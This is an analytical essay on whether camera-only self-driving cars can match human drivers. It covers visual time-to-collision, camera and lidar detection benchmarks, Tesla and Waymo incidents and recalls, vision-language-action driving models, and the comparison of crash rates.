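Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 60 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 15 metres per second. The car is 60 pixels wide in the image. Half a second later, it is 52.5 metres away and 68.6 pixels wide, so it has grown at 17.1 pixels per second. Dividing 60 by 17.1 gives 3.5 seconds, which is the time left before a collision if the closing speed stays the same. The calculation uses neither the car's actual width nor its distance, and would give the same answer for a lorry twice as wide, twice as far away and closing twice as fast. A one-pixel error in the measured growth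 over that half second would put the answer between 3.1 and 4.0 seconds.

The same quantity shows whether the driver is braking hard enough. For a car braking steadily at a rate a, τ changes at the rate

−1 + Za/V².

If a car will stop exactly at the obstacle, Z = V²/2a and τ changes at a rate of −½. If τ falls by more than half a second every second, the driver has to brake harder. *Visual Control of Braking* describes an experiment in which people braked to stop a simulated approach to an object. On average, τ fell by 0.51 seconds per second, with no overall difference between a patterned ground, which gave clues to speed and distance, and a blank background. Some psychologists think people instead divide a perceived distance by a perceived speed. The case for cameras does not depend on which explanation is right, since the image contains the information either way.

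Multiplying time to collision by the speedometer reading also gives the distance to anything stationary (Z = Vτ). A car travelling at 60 mph towards a stopped lorry, with τ at 5 seconds, is 134 metres away. To stop in time it has to brake at V/(2τ), or about 0.27 g, well within what tyres can do on a wet road.

The method does have a maximum range. Lee (1972), in *Theory of visual information available for vehicle control*, had already concluded that the danger of hitting a vehicle ahead increases with the smallest visual motion a driver can detect. Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, the documentation for a model of driver behaviour, gives the longest time to collision that a driver can perceive as

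√(W/Vω),

where ω is that smallest detectable growth rate. Researchers often put ω at about 0.003 radians per second for people. For a stationary car seen from another car at 60 mph, the limit is then 4.7 seconds, or 127 metres, well short of the 173 metres that American engineers allow for stopping. If software can measure one pixel of growth in half a second, its limit is 8.2 seconds, or 220 metres. So a camera can plausibly do better than people here, although it still has to find the outline of a car about 16 pixels wide.

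In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues described a warning system that calculates time to collision from the size and position of vehicles in the image, without estimating their distance first. But a car does need distances to determine whether it will fit when merging into a gap or passing a parked van.

### Building a scene from several cameras

Most self-driving software therefore tries to reconstruct the space around the car. One way is to estimate the distance of every pixel and turn the pixels into points in space, like those a lidar produces. Wang, Chao and colleagues did this in *Pseudo-LiDAR From Visual Depth Estimation* (2019) and gave the points to detection software written for lidar. On KITTI, the detection accuracy of camera-based systems for objects within 30 metres rose from 22% to 74%. They argued that changing how the software represented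 depth mattered more than the quality of the depth estimates.

The improvement surprised people who had assumed that cameras lacked the information. In the same period, *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud* reported scores of 13.6% for single-camera systems and 86.5% for lidar on a standard test on KITTI's cars.

Yurong You and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found that the stereo systems detected objects reliably but placed the whole object too near or too far. They reduced this error by training the network on errors in metres. Training on errors in pixels had given too much weight to nearby objects. Adding a simple four-beam lidar, of a kind that cost about $600, improved the results by another 27%. They were unsure whether stereo cameras could ever match a full lidar.

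Pseudo-lidar must assign a distance to each pixel before it detects objects. Later systems postpone this step. A network first converts each camera image into features, lists of numbers that describe what each patch shows. It then uses the cameras' positions to transfer the features to a shared map of the ground seen from above. If a patch could be 30 or 40 metres away, the network can put some of its features at both distances and use other cameras or earlier frames to determine which is right. A lorry that spans two camera images becomes one object on the map.

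Other detectors keep a list of candidate objects instead of a map. *CAM3DNet* (2026) carries 256 candidates from each frame to the next, moving each one according to its estimated velocity and the car's own motion. This gives the network several views of an object even if the object is moving.

Occupancy prediction software divides the space around the car into small blocks and predicts whether each one is empty or filled, and sometimes what fills it and how it is moving. It does not need to identify an object to mark its space as filled, so it could register a fridge in the road as an obstacle. Tesla replaced its ultrasonic sensors with a network of this kind.

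The computation needed grows quickly with range. A volume 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high, divided into blocks 40 centimetres wide, has 640,000 blocks. Extending it to 250 metres in every direction raises the number to 25 million. Top-down maps have the same problem. When Ghilotti and colleagues stretched an existing driving model to cover an area 250 metres square, each square of its map was 1.25 metres wide, too coarse to show debris.

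An occupancy network learns from examples, so it can mark an occupied block of space as empty if the image looks like open road. Developers often use lidar to measure the correct distances for training.

### Cameras against lidar on the same data

Researchers compare the two on public recordings in which people have marked the true position of every object. One of the most widely used, nuScenes, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains its scoring, which counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough, along the ground, to the true centre of an object of the same class. Mean average precision, or mAP, combines how many of the real objects the software finds with how many it reports that aren't there, and 100% is perfect. A second score, NDS, gives half its weight to mAP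 and half to errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes.

On the nuScenes test set, CAM3DNet scores 57.1% mAP using cameras alone, while *PointSlice* (2025) scores 67.6% using lidar alone. The gap is larger on Argoverse 2, which covers longer distances. CAM3DNet scores 26.6% there, and PointSlice scores 38.7%.

Torc's lorry recordings give the clearest breakdown by distance. Ghilotti and colleagues trained several networks on them, and the table gives the mAP of three. The first only has to draw a box round each object in the image, so its scores show what the cameras recorded. The other two have to locate objects in three-dimensional space.

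| Task | Sensor | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline objects in the image | Camera | 63.9% | 54.6% | 43.2% |
| Place objects in space | Camera | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Place objects in space | Lidar | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% |

The camera system is slightly better than lidar at close range and almost useless beyond 150 metres. The two tasks use different scoring rules, so their rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the first row shows that many distant objects were visible in the images but the camera system failed to place them.

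Several things exaggerate this failure. The camera networks ran on images shrunk to a third of their size to fit in memory. The lorry carried seven long-range lidars, far more than any ordinary car, and Torc has a commercial interest in long-range sensing. *SimPB++* (2026) has since beaten the camera detector, Far3D, on Argoverse 2 in every distance band out to 150 metres. But these points are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.3% and 22%.

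Stored maps can close much of the gap between cameras and lidar. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives a camera detector a lidar map of the street from an earlier trip. *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists that detector at 39.7% mAP on Argoverse 2, about level with lidar alone. The second paper builds its own map from camera images and finds that this less precise map still helps. A car with such a map needs no lidar, but someone must have driven the street before, a kind of dependence Tesla has tried to avoid.

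Lidar has its largest advantage at night. *WorkIng* (2026) reports nuScenes detection scores (NDS) of 82% for lidar and 44% for cameras in night recordings of American-style highway work zones. The lidar detector scored 79% by day, so darkness did not obviously hurt its performance. Day and night are hard to compare, though, because the night scores leave out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians, which were too rare in the recordings. The camera detector, PETR, is several years old. On the nuScenes benchmark, CAM3DNet scores 51% and PETR's successor scores 42%, so a current camera system would probably do better in the work zones too.

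Rain affects lidar as well as cameras. *RESOLVE* (2026), which uses roadside sensors, shows that raindrops weaken the laser's echoes and shorten its range, and that even a high-resolution lidar can miss nearby objects. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) simulated blocked sensors on nuScenes and found that heavy blockage cut a lidar-only system's score from 64.7% to 34.1%. Good figures comparing cameras with lidar in real rain are harder to find, partly because developers often simulate bad weather. *UniDA3D* (2026), for example, tests camera detectors on nuScenes images altered to look like night, haze and rain, and these alterations may not reproduce the effect of water on a lens.

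### What the scores miss

Small errors in distance heavily lower a camera system's detection score. If a system detects a car 50 metres away but places it at 55, the standard scoring usually counts one missed car and one false detection. *LET-3D-AP* (2022), from work at Waymo, proposes a more forgiving score. It slides each detection along the line of sight to match the true object, provided the error is within a set percentage of the object's distance. With a tolerance above 10%, the best camera detectors of the time beat popular lidar detectors. The camera detectors were good at noticing objects but weak at measuring how far away they were.

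CAM3DNet's results on the Waymo Open Dataset, Waymo's public recordings, fit this. It scores 57.6% under the rule that tolerates some distance error and 41.3% when larger distance errors lower the score. If the tolerance was the usual 10%, the objects it matched were off by about 3% of their distance, or 1.5 metres at 50 metres. An error of that size could matter a good deal when merging in front of a lorry, though it is harmless for deciding when to brake for one.

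The direction of the error matters too. A car that places an obstacle too close will brake early, while one that places it too far away may hit it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, describe a score that tolerates the first kind of error and penalises the second. Across the detectors they compared in simulated driving, the correlation with collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for a version of NDS that included their score. When they trained a camera-based driving model to avoid placing objects too far away, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although its NDS fell slightly. Standard error measures also penalised camera detectors more than their score did, so part of the benchmark gap between cameras and lidar has little to do with safety.

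Other scoring rules favour lidar or hide weaknesses in both lidar and cameras. nuScenes leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, so a camera gets no credit for seeing something those sensors missed. *SFMNet* (2025) notes that Waymo's harder test includes only objects with at least one lidar point. nuScenes also ignores vehicles beyond 50 metres, pedestrians beyond 40 and traffic cones beyond 30. A car at 60 mph covers 50 metres in less than two seconds, so a high nuScenes score doesn't show that a system can see far enough for motorway driving.

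The detection scores also treat each frame separately. A system that misses each pedestrian in one frame out of ten gets about the same score as one that never detects one pedestrian in ten, though only the second is likely to hit somebody. The tests use a fixed list of classes, ten in nuScenes, so they may not count an overturned trailer or a ladder. The gaps measured here are between public research systems. Tesla does not publish scores on these datasets, and its gap could be smaller because it trains on far more video than they contain.

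### The white trailer

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove without braking under the side of a lorry's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky.

The car had a forward radar as well as a camera, so the crash is not direct evidence against camera-only driving. Musk said at the time that the radar ignored anything resembling an overhead sign, to avoid unnecessary braking. Mobileye's camera system was built to recognise the backs of vehicles, and the company said it was not designed for vehicles crossing the car's path. A similar crash killed the driver of a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019.

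The distance to a trailer seen from the side is hard to recover because its body does not touch the road. If the lower edge is 1.1 metres up and the camera is 1.4 metres up, then at 100 metres the edge is only 6 pixels below the horizon. Software that took this edge for the trailer's contact with the road would place the trailer 467 metres away. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2016, but a network that relied on ground contact, as MonoDepth did, could make this mistake.

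Time to collision would have given a better answer. At 100 metres, a 16-metre-long trailer is 320 pixels wide, and at the car's speed of 74 mph it would have been growing by about 100 pixels a second. Software can easily measure that growth if it can find the trailer's edges, which is harder with a white trailer against a white sky. Occupancy prediction is meant for cases like this because it only has to detect that something fills the space at windscreen height.

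### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTube presenter and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall printed with a picture of the road behind it. The Tesla went through the wall, while a car with lidar stopped. Many viewers took this as proof that cameras are not enough.

Shop4Tesla, an accessory seller, points out that Rober was using the older Autopilot, not FSD. Tesla Oracle, a site friendly to Tesla, complains in *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) that he did not give the software version or the car's age. It also argues that any version would have failed if the driver had driven manually up to 40 mph and engaged Autopilot at the last moment. Rober later posted raw footage of the test.

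Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated Mark Rober's wall test within days using FSD. Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025) reports that his 2022 Model Y, with third-generation hardware and FSD version 12.5.4.2, repeatedly failed to detect the wall, and he had to brake by hand. According to InsideEVs, a newer version was available for that car but probably would not have changed the result. Paul then tried a Cybertruck with fourth-generation hardware and FSD version 13.2.8, and Futurism reports that it stopped on its own. MotorBiscuit reports that it stopped again on a second run and that the Cybertruck's runs took place in the evening.

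From the right spot, the painted wall sends the camera the same light as the real road, so the two look identical in a single image, however sharp it is. Their images change differently as the car moves. At 40 mph, a car 40 metres from the wall is 2.2 seconds from reaching it, and a painted detail 100 pixels from the centre of the image moves outwards at 45 pixels a second. If that detail were part of a real road 200 metres ahead, it would move at 9 pixels a second. A camera easily records that difference, but the Model Y's software did not use it well enough.

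The Cybertruck's success shows that a camera-only car can detect the wall, which refutes the claim that only lidar can. It does not show what made the difference, because the camera, computer, software and light all changed together. Carscoops notes that Paul did not test FSD in rain or with a mannequin. Two stops also provide little evidence about how reliable the software is, or how often it brakes for harmless pictures, such as a landscape printed on the back of a lorry.

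## Whether driving needs a general understanding of the world

The extraction premise is that a machine can get from the cameras' signal whatever a brain gets from the eyes' signal. Researchers can measure how well a machine does this for distance and motion, but the main objection to the argument concerns the rest of what a driver has to understand. Human drivers show that eyes and a human brain are enough for driving, but they don't show whether a lesser brain would be enough. In the earlier notation, people compute f(E, N, K), where K is what the driver knows about the world. A car with only a small part of K could fail even with perfect cameras.

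The missing ability would be general perception, which means being able to recognise and understand unfamiliar things and situations, including working out what other people intend. A system can be good at one part of this and poor at another.

| Part of general perception | Hard case | What lidar adds |
|---|---|---|
| New objects | A bag or a tyre in the lane | Shows that something is there and how big it is |
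| Physical prediction | A flooded road | Little, because it does not measure the depth of muddy water |
| Other people's intentions | A ball rolling into the road | Nothing while the child is out of sight |
| Rules and gestures | An officer overruling a signal, or a stop sign printed on a poster | Size and position, but not meaning |
| Doubt about one's own view | A van blocking the view of the officer | A second measurement to compare with the cameras |

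### Musk, Karpathy and LeCun

Musk accepted the substance of the objection in April 2021, when he wrote that a major part of real-world AI had to be solved first. Gizmodo called the post correct but perhaps painfully obvious. Musk used the premise that roads are designed for human eyes as a reason to expect driving to be hard. Engineers who design roads around drivers' expectations leave out whatever people already know, so a machine has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

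In 2019 Karpathy applied the objection to lidar. Morris reports in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree* that Karpathy said lidar systems have trouble telling a plastic bag from a rubber tyre. He said lidar is a shortcut around recognition and "gives a false sense of progress".

He was right that measuring the distance to an object does not identify it, so every developer has to solve recognition. But Waymo's cars carry more cameras than Tesla's, and lidar gives them some protection while recognition is still imperfect. For example, lidar would have received an echo from the fridge in the road that the depth network failed to detect, even if no software could identify it.

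Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that adolescents can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because they already have a model of how the world works. A learner who has never skidded knows that taking a bend too fast is dangerous, while a system that learns by trial and error might need thousands of attempts to discover this. By the age of 16 a person has been awake for more than 80,000 hours, and 20 hours of driving practice is about 0.025 per cent of that.

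Machines learn to drive less efficiently than people. Tesla's cars had recorded over a billion miles by 2019, which at 30 mph is more than a million times the teenager's 20 hours. Machines may still become competent with enough practice, however. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is also only a novice, and drivers' crash rates keep falling long after they get their licences. LeCun's point is strongest for the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together frequent. A billion ordinary miles may contain few examples of any one kind, whereas a person can use knowledge from outside driving.

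### The hard cases

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, when a ball rolls out from between parked cars 25 metres ahead. A child follows it 1.5 seconds later. On a dry road, a car that begins to brake half a second after the ball appears will stop in about 20 metres. A car that treats the ball as harmless will have travelled about 20 metres by the time the child steps out. With the same half-second delay, it will reach the child before its brakes come on.

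Neither a camera nor a lidar could have detected the child behind the parked cars. The car that stopped did so only because its software connected balls with children. A programmer can write that rule, and a network can learn it from examples. But an ice-cream van, a dog lead stretched across the pavement and a car door that has just opened all call for similar inferences, and nobody can list every such clue in advance.

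In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, records one injury. The crash alone doesn't show that the software failed to anticipate the child, because a child can run out too late for any driver to stop.

In Karpathy's example of the bag and the tyre, a lidar with pulses 0.1 degrees apart puts three or four pulses across a 60-centimetre tyre at 100 metres. The camera used in the earlier distance examples puts 12 pixels across it and also records its colour. Movement also helps tell the two apart, since a bag drifts and changes shape when a lorry passes. The software has to decide quickly, because braking hard for a bag on a motorway risks a collision from behind and hitting a tyre can damage the car.

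Software can sometimes use geometry to tell a real stop sign from one printed on a poster. A real sign 76 centimetres wide at 50 metres and a printed one twice as wide at 100 metres both appear about 30 pixels wide. After the car has moved 10 metres, the real sign is 38 pixels wide and the printed one 34, which shows that they differ in size and distance. That method fails if the printed sign is life-size, or if a lorry is carrying real signs to a roadworks site. The driver then has to know that people put advertisements on bus shelters and that signs carried as cargo don't apply to traffic. A stored map would help by showing where the permanent signs are, but it would not include one that a crew put up that morning.

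Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice to NHTSA, describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected the water and identified it as possibly impassable, so its sensors had worked, but it drove on at reduced speed. People estimate depth from how far the water has risen up a kerb or another car, and they too sometimes get it wrong and drive in.

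Waymo also had a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had updated the software by 6 November 2026 and later issued a recall. The car seems to have understood the gesture but not that an instruction still applies when the person who gave it is hidden. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a harder case, in which the person waving the car through a red light is not an officer.

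### Errors of understanding in cars with lidar

The flood and the officer suggest that the objection applies to multi-sensor cars as well as camera-only ones. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, yet official records describe several situations that the cars detected but misunderstood.

The best-documented errors involve school buses. American drivers must stop, usually in both directions, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then moved off too early. Waymo had designed the software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After the company released a new method in August 2025 for predicting what other road users intended, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to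 the bus, or to another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

So the cars had recognised the bus but followed a sensible rule when another rule should have overridden it. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 recalled cars by 17 November 2025.

The correction did not end the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo citing 19 documented incidents and asked it to stop driving when children were going to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in an email whether it would comply. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the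 correction.

Freeway roadworks caused another series of errors. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A lidar can measure the position of every cone to within centimetres, but the car also has to know that a row of cones means the lane is closed.

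Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and another three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Waymo's new recall covered 4,488 cars.

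In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were making a rolling road block, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan recalls meeting one for the first time after moving to California. He did not know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind because an officer swerving across the road with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. He used general perception to work out what the officer wanted, without a rule or a previous example to follow.

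Karpathy could fairly cite these records, because precise distance measurements did not prevent any of the errors. A car with only cameras might have made the same ones, so the records are no evidence that camera-only cars are worse. Lidar reduces the need for general perception mainly with unfamiliar solid objects, which a car can avoid without knowing what they are.

### Narrowing the task and asking for help

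People who think the objection is overstated reply that driving requires much less than general intelligence. A driver doesn't need to follow a novel or fix a tap. A company can narrow the task further by limiting where, when, how fast and in what weather the car drives. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might be under water, while it worked on a permanent fix. Its retreat from freeways is a larger restriction of the same kind.

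The reply works well for hazards that someone can foresee and locate. It also works better on city streets than on freeways, because a car that can't interpret a scene can usually stop and wait in a city, while stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. A camera-only car could use the same restrictions. But Musk wants a "generalized solution", a car that drives wherever people do, and each restriction sacrifices some of that generality.

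A company can also give the car some human understanding through remote assistance. A remote person advises the car without driving it, often by answering a single question, and so supplies a missing piece of K.

The answer from remote staff can be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the agent replied. The software had rightly referred an uncertain reading to a person, who misunderstood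 the scene.

Remote assistance can also become overloaded when many cars meet the same difficulty at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. From about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than usual. Cars waiting at junctions for answers added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service within the hour.

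Suppose a fleet has 829 cars, the number that drove in the affected area that day. If each car asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, four people can just keep up. If dark traffic signals raise the rate to one request per car every five minutes, the fleet needs 83 people.

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area affected by the blackout. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had nothing to do with dark signals. A person who passes two dark signals in a row concludes that the power is out and isn't puzzled by the third. Waymo has since built a way to tell all its cars that a whole district has lost power.

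Remote staff can help a car only if its software recognises that it needs help. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, so nothing prompted them to request help. A company that relies on remote assistance therefore needs software that is good at detecting when it does not understand a scene, whatever sensors it uses. NHTSA is asking Tesla a similar question, about whether its software detects when fog or glare impairs its cameras.

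### From VaMP to language models

Early camera-based driving systems had almost no general knowledge of the world. VaMP, Dickmanns's 1995 Mercedes, had four cameras with two focal lengths on moving mounts that imitated the eye's quick jumps. Its software compared the images with models of roads and vehicles that engineers had written by hand. On a journey from Munich to Copenhagen and back, it exceeded 175 km/h and once drove 158 kilometres without help, but the safety driver had to intervene every 9 kilometres on average. Among other things, VaMP could not handle roadworks that its engineers had not modelled. Roadworks also took Waymo's cars off freeways in 2026.

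Most recent research uses end-to-end driving models, in which one neural network turns sensor input into a driving path or controls. Waymo built EMMA, a 2024 research model of this kind, on Google's general-purpose AI model Gemini because Gemini had already learned a great deal about the world from other material. EMMA took in camera images and handled planning, object detection and road understanding as language tasks. Waymo acknowledged that EMMA could process only a few frames at a time and needed a lot of computation, and the company's robotaxis kept their lidar.

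Researchers now call such systems vision-language-action models. They are the most direct answer to LeCun because they start with knowledge from outside driving, as a teenage learner does.

Waymo tested a stripped-down version of EMMA that comes close to his comparison. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, trained a small version of Gemini on 2,037 driving clips of 20 seconds each, about 11 hours, and on no other Waymo driving data. The model received images from the current moment only, with the views from eight cameras combined into one picture of 768 by 768 pixels. Each camera contributed about a seventeenth of the pixels that one of Tesla's older cameras records. The model still scored only slightly below a purpose-built driving network on a test of rare situations.

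### A test made of rare situations

Waymo's public WOD-E2E dataset contains 4,021 clips of uncommon driving situations. Models receive camera images, the car's recent motion and a simple instruction to go left, right or straight, but no lidar. To find the clips, the researchers searched their driving logs for such things as debris, cyclists losing control and uniformed people directing traffic. In one set of 6.4 million miles, an automatic search kept 0.1%, and people then rejected about 70% of that. The remaining 0.03% amounts to about four miles a year for someone who drives 12,000. Many fatal situations are far rarer, and the 4,021 clips may not include them.

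The model has to predict the car's path for the next five seconds. Trained raters have already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, deducting points for danger, illegality, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. At three and at five seconds, the test compares the model's position with each rated path. If s is the rater's score and q is the error divided by the permitted error, the model receives

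s × 0.1^(q − 1) when q is above 1, and s otherwise.

At ordinary speeds the permitted sideways error is 1 metre at three seconds and 1.8 metres at five. A model that follows a path rated 10 but is 1.2 metres to one side at three seconds scores 6.3 at that point. If it is within the limit at five seconds, it scores 10 there, for an average of about 8.2. No clip can score below 4.

The table combines results from Xu and colleagues with later results from *DriveMA* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model that set a record score in May 2026.

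| Model | Built on a language model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| RAP | No | 8.04 |
| DriveMA-4B | Yes | 8.08 |

DriveMA scores 0.04 points higher than RAP, a planner without a language model. This test does not show a large benefit from general knowledge, though such knowledge may well help.

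An average can also hide failures. A score of 8 could come from earning 8 on every clip, or from earning 9 on four clips in five and the minimum of 4 on the fifth. The second model would be useless as a driver. Raters also chose moments when the recorded car had already begun to react, and the models receive its speed and acceleration. They may therefore infer part of the right answer from the car's motion, without understanding the scene.

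### Tests in which mistakes have consequences

The Waymo test is open-loop, meaning the model proposes a path but the recording continues regardless. In a closed-loop test, the model's own actions change what it sees next. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the next image is taken from there, and it may drift further. *BLUE* (2026) notes that open-loop tests hide errors that would build up in real driving.

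Closed-loop tests need a simulator that can produce new camera images. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and renders the view from wherever the simulated car goes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a path, and scores it by the average number of kilometres between events in which the car leaves the road or comes too close to something. In one example, the model correctly inferred that it should give way at an all-way stop to cars that had entered the junction earlier.

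Improving a model's open-loop predictions can make it drive worse. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested AutoVLA in a simulated conflict with another road user. The original model got through safely in 59.5% of runs. That figure fell to 22.7% after further open-loop training and rose to 78.5% after two rounds of closed-loop training. In similar runs without the hazard, the retrained model avoided any incident 96.3% of the time, so it had not just learned to stop for everything.

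Other people's intentions are harder to simulate, because the simulated people need intentions of their own. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to control the other road users, following written instructions and responding to what the car does. The best planning systems still struggled to finish their trips safely and efficiently. The test concerns planning, the step after perception, so it is not clear that better sensors would have helped.

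Reasoning in words can take too long when a car is moving. A model that writes 40 words at 50 words a second takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels about 21 metres. *BLUE* adds a small switch to a finished driving model so that it produces language only when that is worthwhile. Its tests include 100 ordinary routes and 100 with rare events such as animals crossing and blocked roads.

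The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that developers could use language during training and leave it out of the car, though unusual road users and ambiguous human signals may require reasoning while driving. It also warns that a model's explanation can hide the real cause of its action. For example, a car might report "yielding to the pedestrian" when it slowed because the vehicle ahead did.

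Developers can also add the missing examples. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns ordinary single-camera videos of rare events into training scenes for cars with several cameras. Training on these scenes made driving models more robust in closed-loop tests in AlpaSim. With this method, developers can use video that anyone has filmed, such as dashcam clips, as well as their own company's logs.

The most recent evidence suggests that these models may not use all the knowledge they contain. *ReactBench-AD* (November 2026), by researchers at the University of Limerick and the parts maker Valeo, tested six driving models, four of them vision-language-action models, with objects that appeared in the car's path. The models reacted weakly, often barely at all, although models of this kind score well on standard benchmarks.

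The researchers then gave one of them, ReCogDrive, brief extra training on edited scenes in which the right response was to brake hard. Afterwards it reacted much better, including to kinds of object that were not in the training scenes, and its ordinary driving hardly got worse. A model that had to learn from scratch what counts as an obstacle would probably have needed far more examples. It seems more likely that ReCogDrive could already recognise the objects but had never learned to brake for them, because ordinary driving data contain so few emergencies.

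## What human-level driving means and whether it is enough

Whether a camera-only car drives at human level depends on which drivers it is compared with, and Musk and Karpathy don't specify this. A car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. Human drivers are good evidence that cameras are enough to meet some of these standards, but poor evidence for others.

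### Comparing two crash rates

If a car has k crashes in m miles, and the human drivers in the comparison have K crashes in M miles, the ratio of their crash rates is

R = (k/m)/(K/M).

The car drives at human level if R is no more than 1. In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated R for Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million miles, the cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so R was 0.32.

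Crash rates for human drivers and driverless cars have to count the same thing. Suppose two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits a human-driven car every 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but it looks twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a driverless fleet with the 1.9 figure makes it look much worse than it is.

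Crash reporting also differs between automated cars and human drivers. Companies had to tell NHTSA about slight contacts that most people would never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged that only 22% were, or might have been, serious enough for a person to report.

### Deaths, injuries and dents

Death is the most important crash outcome and the most consistently defined. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026, estimates that 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of the year, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. That is one death every 98 million miles, or about 8,000 years of driving at 12,000 miles a year.

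This figure depends on which deaths are counted. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, gives 1.12 for the same six months in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. The Council includes deaths on private property and deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts deaths on public roads within 30 days. The figure also varies with the time of year. NHTSA's was 1.05 for the first half of 2025 and 1.10 for the whole year.

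Deaths are so rare per mile that a new fleet must drive an enormous distance before its death rate can be estimated reliably, so most comparisons use injuries or airbag deployments. Injury counts are a flawed measure of how well driverless cars drive, because those cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Four-fifths of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the car had passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human-driven cars to empty vehicles. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and a Tesla with its owner inside doesn't have that benefit.

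### Which roads

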